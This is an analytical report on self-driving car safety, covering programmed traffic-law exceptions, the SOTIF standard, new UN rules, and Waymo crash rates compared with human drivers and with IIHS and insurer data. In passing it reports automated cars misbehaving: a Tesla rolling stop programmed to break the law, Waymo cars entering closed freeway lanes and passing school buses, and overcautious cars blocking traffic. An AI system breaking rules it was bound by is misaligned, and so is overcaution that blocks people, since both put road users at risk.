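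Some illegal shortcuts are still unacceptable. In the rulebook example, the car crosses the line only when a higher rule requires it and the road is clear. No higher rule required Tesla's programmed rolling stop. A ranking of rules can also be wrong, as Waymo's may have been when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

Most of the evidence that breaking traffic law causes harm concerns human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, cites US figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Speeding is another leading cause. These figures are a good reason to make automated cars generally obey the law, but they don't measure the risk of a deliberate exception that a programmer has limited to empty roads.

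Strict driving may also cause harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a very defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Waymo's cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut, though the cause was caution built into their software, not a traffic law.

A more specific worry is that people will run into a car that brakes or keeps to the speed limit when they don't expect it to. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which regularly compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers, allows a rough test. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. Over 271.3 million miles, they had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had. For crashes at intersections, the difference was 96%.

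The way crashes are counted may explain the small improvement more simply than strict driving does. In a typical front-to-rear crash, one car hits another, and both cars count toward the human figure. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but that other drivers hit as often as they hit each other, would have about half as many of these crashes, which is almost exactly Waymo's result. The published totals don't show who caused the 88 crashes, but if other drivers caused most of them, strict driving has not made Waymo's cars much more likely to get hit from behind.

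### Hazards without a broken part

Carmakers have long had a safety standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, which covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017 that a car could meet it perfectly and still "crash into everyone and everything" because of bad logic in its driving decisions.

ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Its title is *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, usually shortened to SOTIF, and it gives guidance on how to design and test for them. The approach, as Koopman and colleagues describe it from an early version, divides all possible situations into four groups:

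| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have shown that the system copes | Developers know that it does not cope |
| Unknown | It would cope, but nobody has checked | It would fail, and nobody knows yet |

Developers try to fix or exclude the known unsafe situations and to discover as many unknown ones as they reasonably can, so that engineers can work on those too.

Uber knew before the Tempe crash that people cross between intersections. Waymo's problem with school buses came from a software update and was probably unknown at first. A developer therefore has to recheck the table with every release, because any release may move a situation from one group to another.

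The standard exists because a system can cause harm even when no part is broken. It guides the search for dangerous situations but cannot list them all.

Regulators have taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. UN News (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

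The January draft set no single number for manufacturers to meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This allows for judgement, but people can disagree about what a competent driver would have done. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

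### How often Waymo's cars crash

The latest comparison from Waymo covers all its driving without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
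| Airbag opened in the Waymo (or benchmark) vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those that injured cyclists 86% rarer. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Waymo took its crash data from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it used police records and estimates of the distance driven in the same counties. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since a mile in a dense city centre is riskier than a mile in a suburb. It also raised the human figure for injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate.

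The differences are much too large to be luck. For serious injuries and deaths, the published figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A fleet with a long-run average of nearly nine could sometimes have only three, but even nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

Choosing which drivers to compare Waymo with is harder. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can have a lower crash rate than average without matching the "competent" driver in the UN rules. Waymo has studied a model of an alert, sober driver in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

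Many people also drive older cars with fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo checked this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

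Some Waymo cars drive with nobody inside to injure. This can't explain the whole result, because the comparison also counts injuries outside the car, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Time of day could also matter, since crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo lacks the data on human driving to correct for it.

### Checks from outside the company

Waymo does this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, applied an earlier version of the method to 56.7 million miles of driving.

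The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS is not completely independent of Waymo, which quotes the institute's research chief on its website under the heading "Safety Research Partners", but it sorted the crash reports itself.

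That sorting required a lot of judgement. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people don't report about half of all crashes. IIHS removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then estimated which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, it kept 22%. Only 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car.

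The results also varied by city:

| City | Police-reportable crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% |
| Austin | +4% |

Waymo had driven too little in Austin for that figure to mean much. The San Francisco figure is more interesting, because Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods, but they also measure different outcomes, and Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller in minor crashes than in serious ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles that found the same pattern, with 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones.

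IIHS directed its strongest criticism at the US reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not the distance their cars drive, which only Waymo publishes. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for the other companies, and Waymo's good results can't be used to judge them. IIHS considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Why deaths are so hard to compare

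Deaths matter most, but they are rare. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock used this rate to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5% for a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers:

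(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

In 2016, driving enough miles to test the death rate of automated cars looked impractical, because a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost the required distance. But its comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, and the company says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately.

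By the same reasoning, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The fleet may have been unable to prevent these deaths, for example if a speeding driver hit one of its cars waiting at a red light. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles.

The human figure is also only a rough comparison, because it covers motorcycles, trucks, freeways and country roads, while Waymo has mostly driven cars on city streets.

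A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions of miles for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a different calculation.

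Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object more fundamentally to counting miles, arguing that the count must start again whenever the software changes. They want automated cars to be a thousand times safer than people, which would take around 30 billion miles to demonstrate. Taken literally, their argument would make road evidence useless, because developers change their software frequently. Waymo combines data from all its releases, as researchers commonly do when they study other safety technology, and relies on separate tests to approve each new release. Combining the data is reasonable for judging the service over several years, but much less informative about the latest release.

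Simulation can test driving software on rare crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator may be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for another, because people may react to a new policy's odd behaviour in ways nobody has modelled. The Chandler result is encouraging, but it can't replace a count of real deaths.

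### Fewer crashes, but different ones

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still make mistakes that hardly any human would make. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, nearly all because they were speeding, drunk, tired or not looking. An automated fleet avoids 90 of these but has eight crashes of a new kind, in which the software misinterprets something obvious to a person. Its total is 18, 82% fewer than the human drivers had. But people would hear about the eight new crashes, nearly half of the fleet's total, because they would seem bizarre.

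Waymo's crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. It had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Their share was larger because other types of crash fell further, not because front-to-rear crashes became more common.

The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so driving past a school bus while a child is crossing or delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes doesn't affect the rate unless there is a collision. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

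An average can also obscure rare but terrible failures. At the rate Cruise estimated for collisions like the one in San Francisco, a fleet that had driven as far as Waymo's would have had between three and 27 of them. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, so three more would hardly change the total. Three would be easier to notice among serious injuries, where the human figure is only 58.

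Temporary faults are also hard to see in averages. Waymo's cars had the conflict over school buses for about nine weeks in 2025 and drove roughly 18 million miles in that time. If the fault had doubled the injury-crash rate in those weeks, the rate for all 271.3 million miles would have risen only from about 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles.
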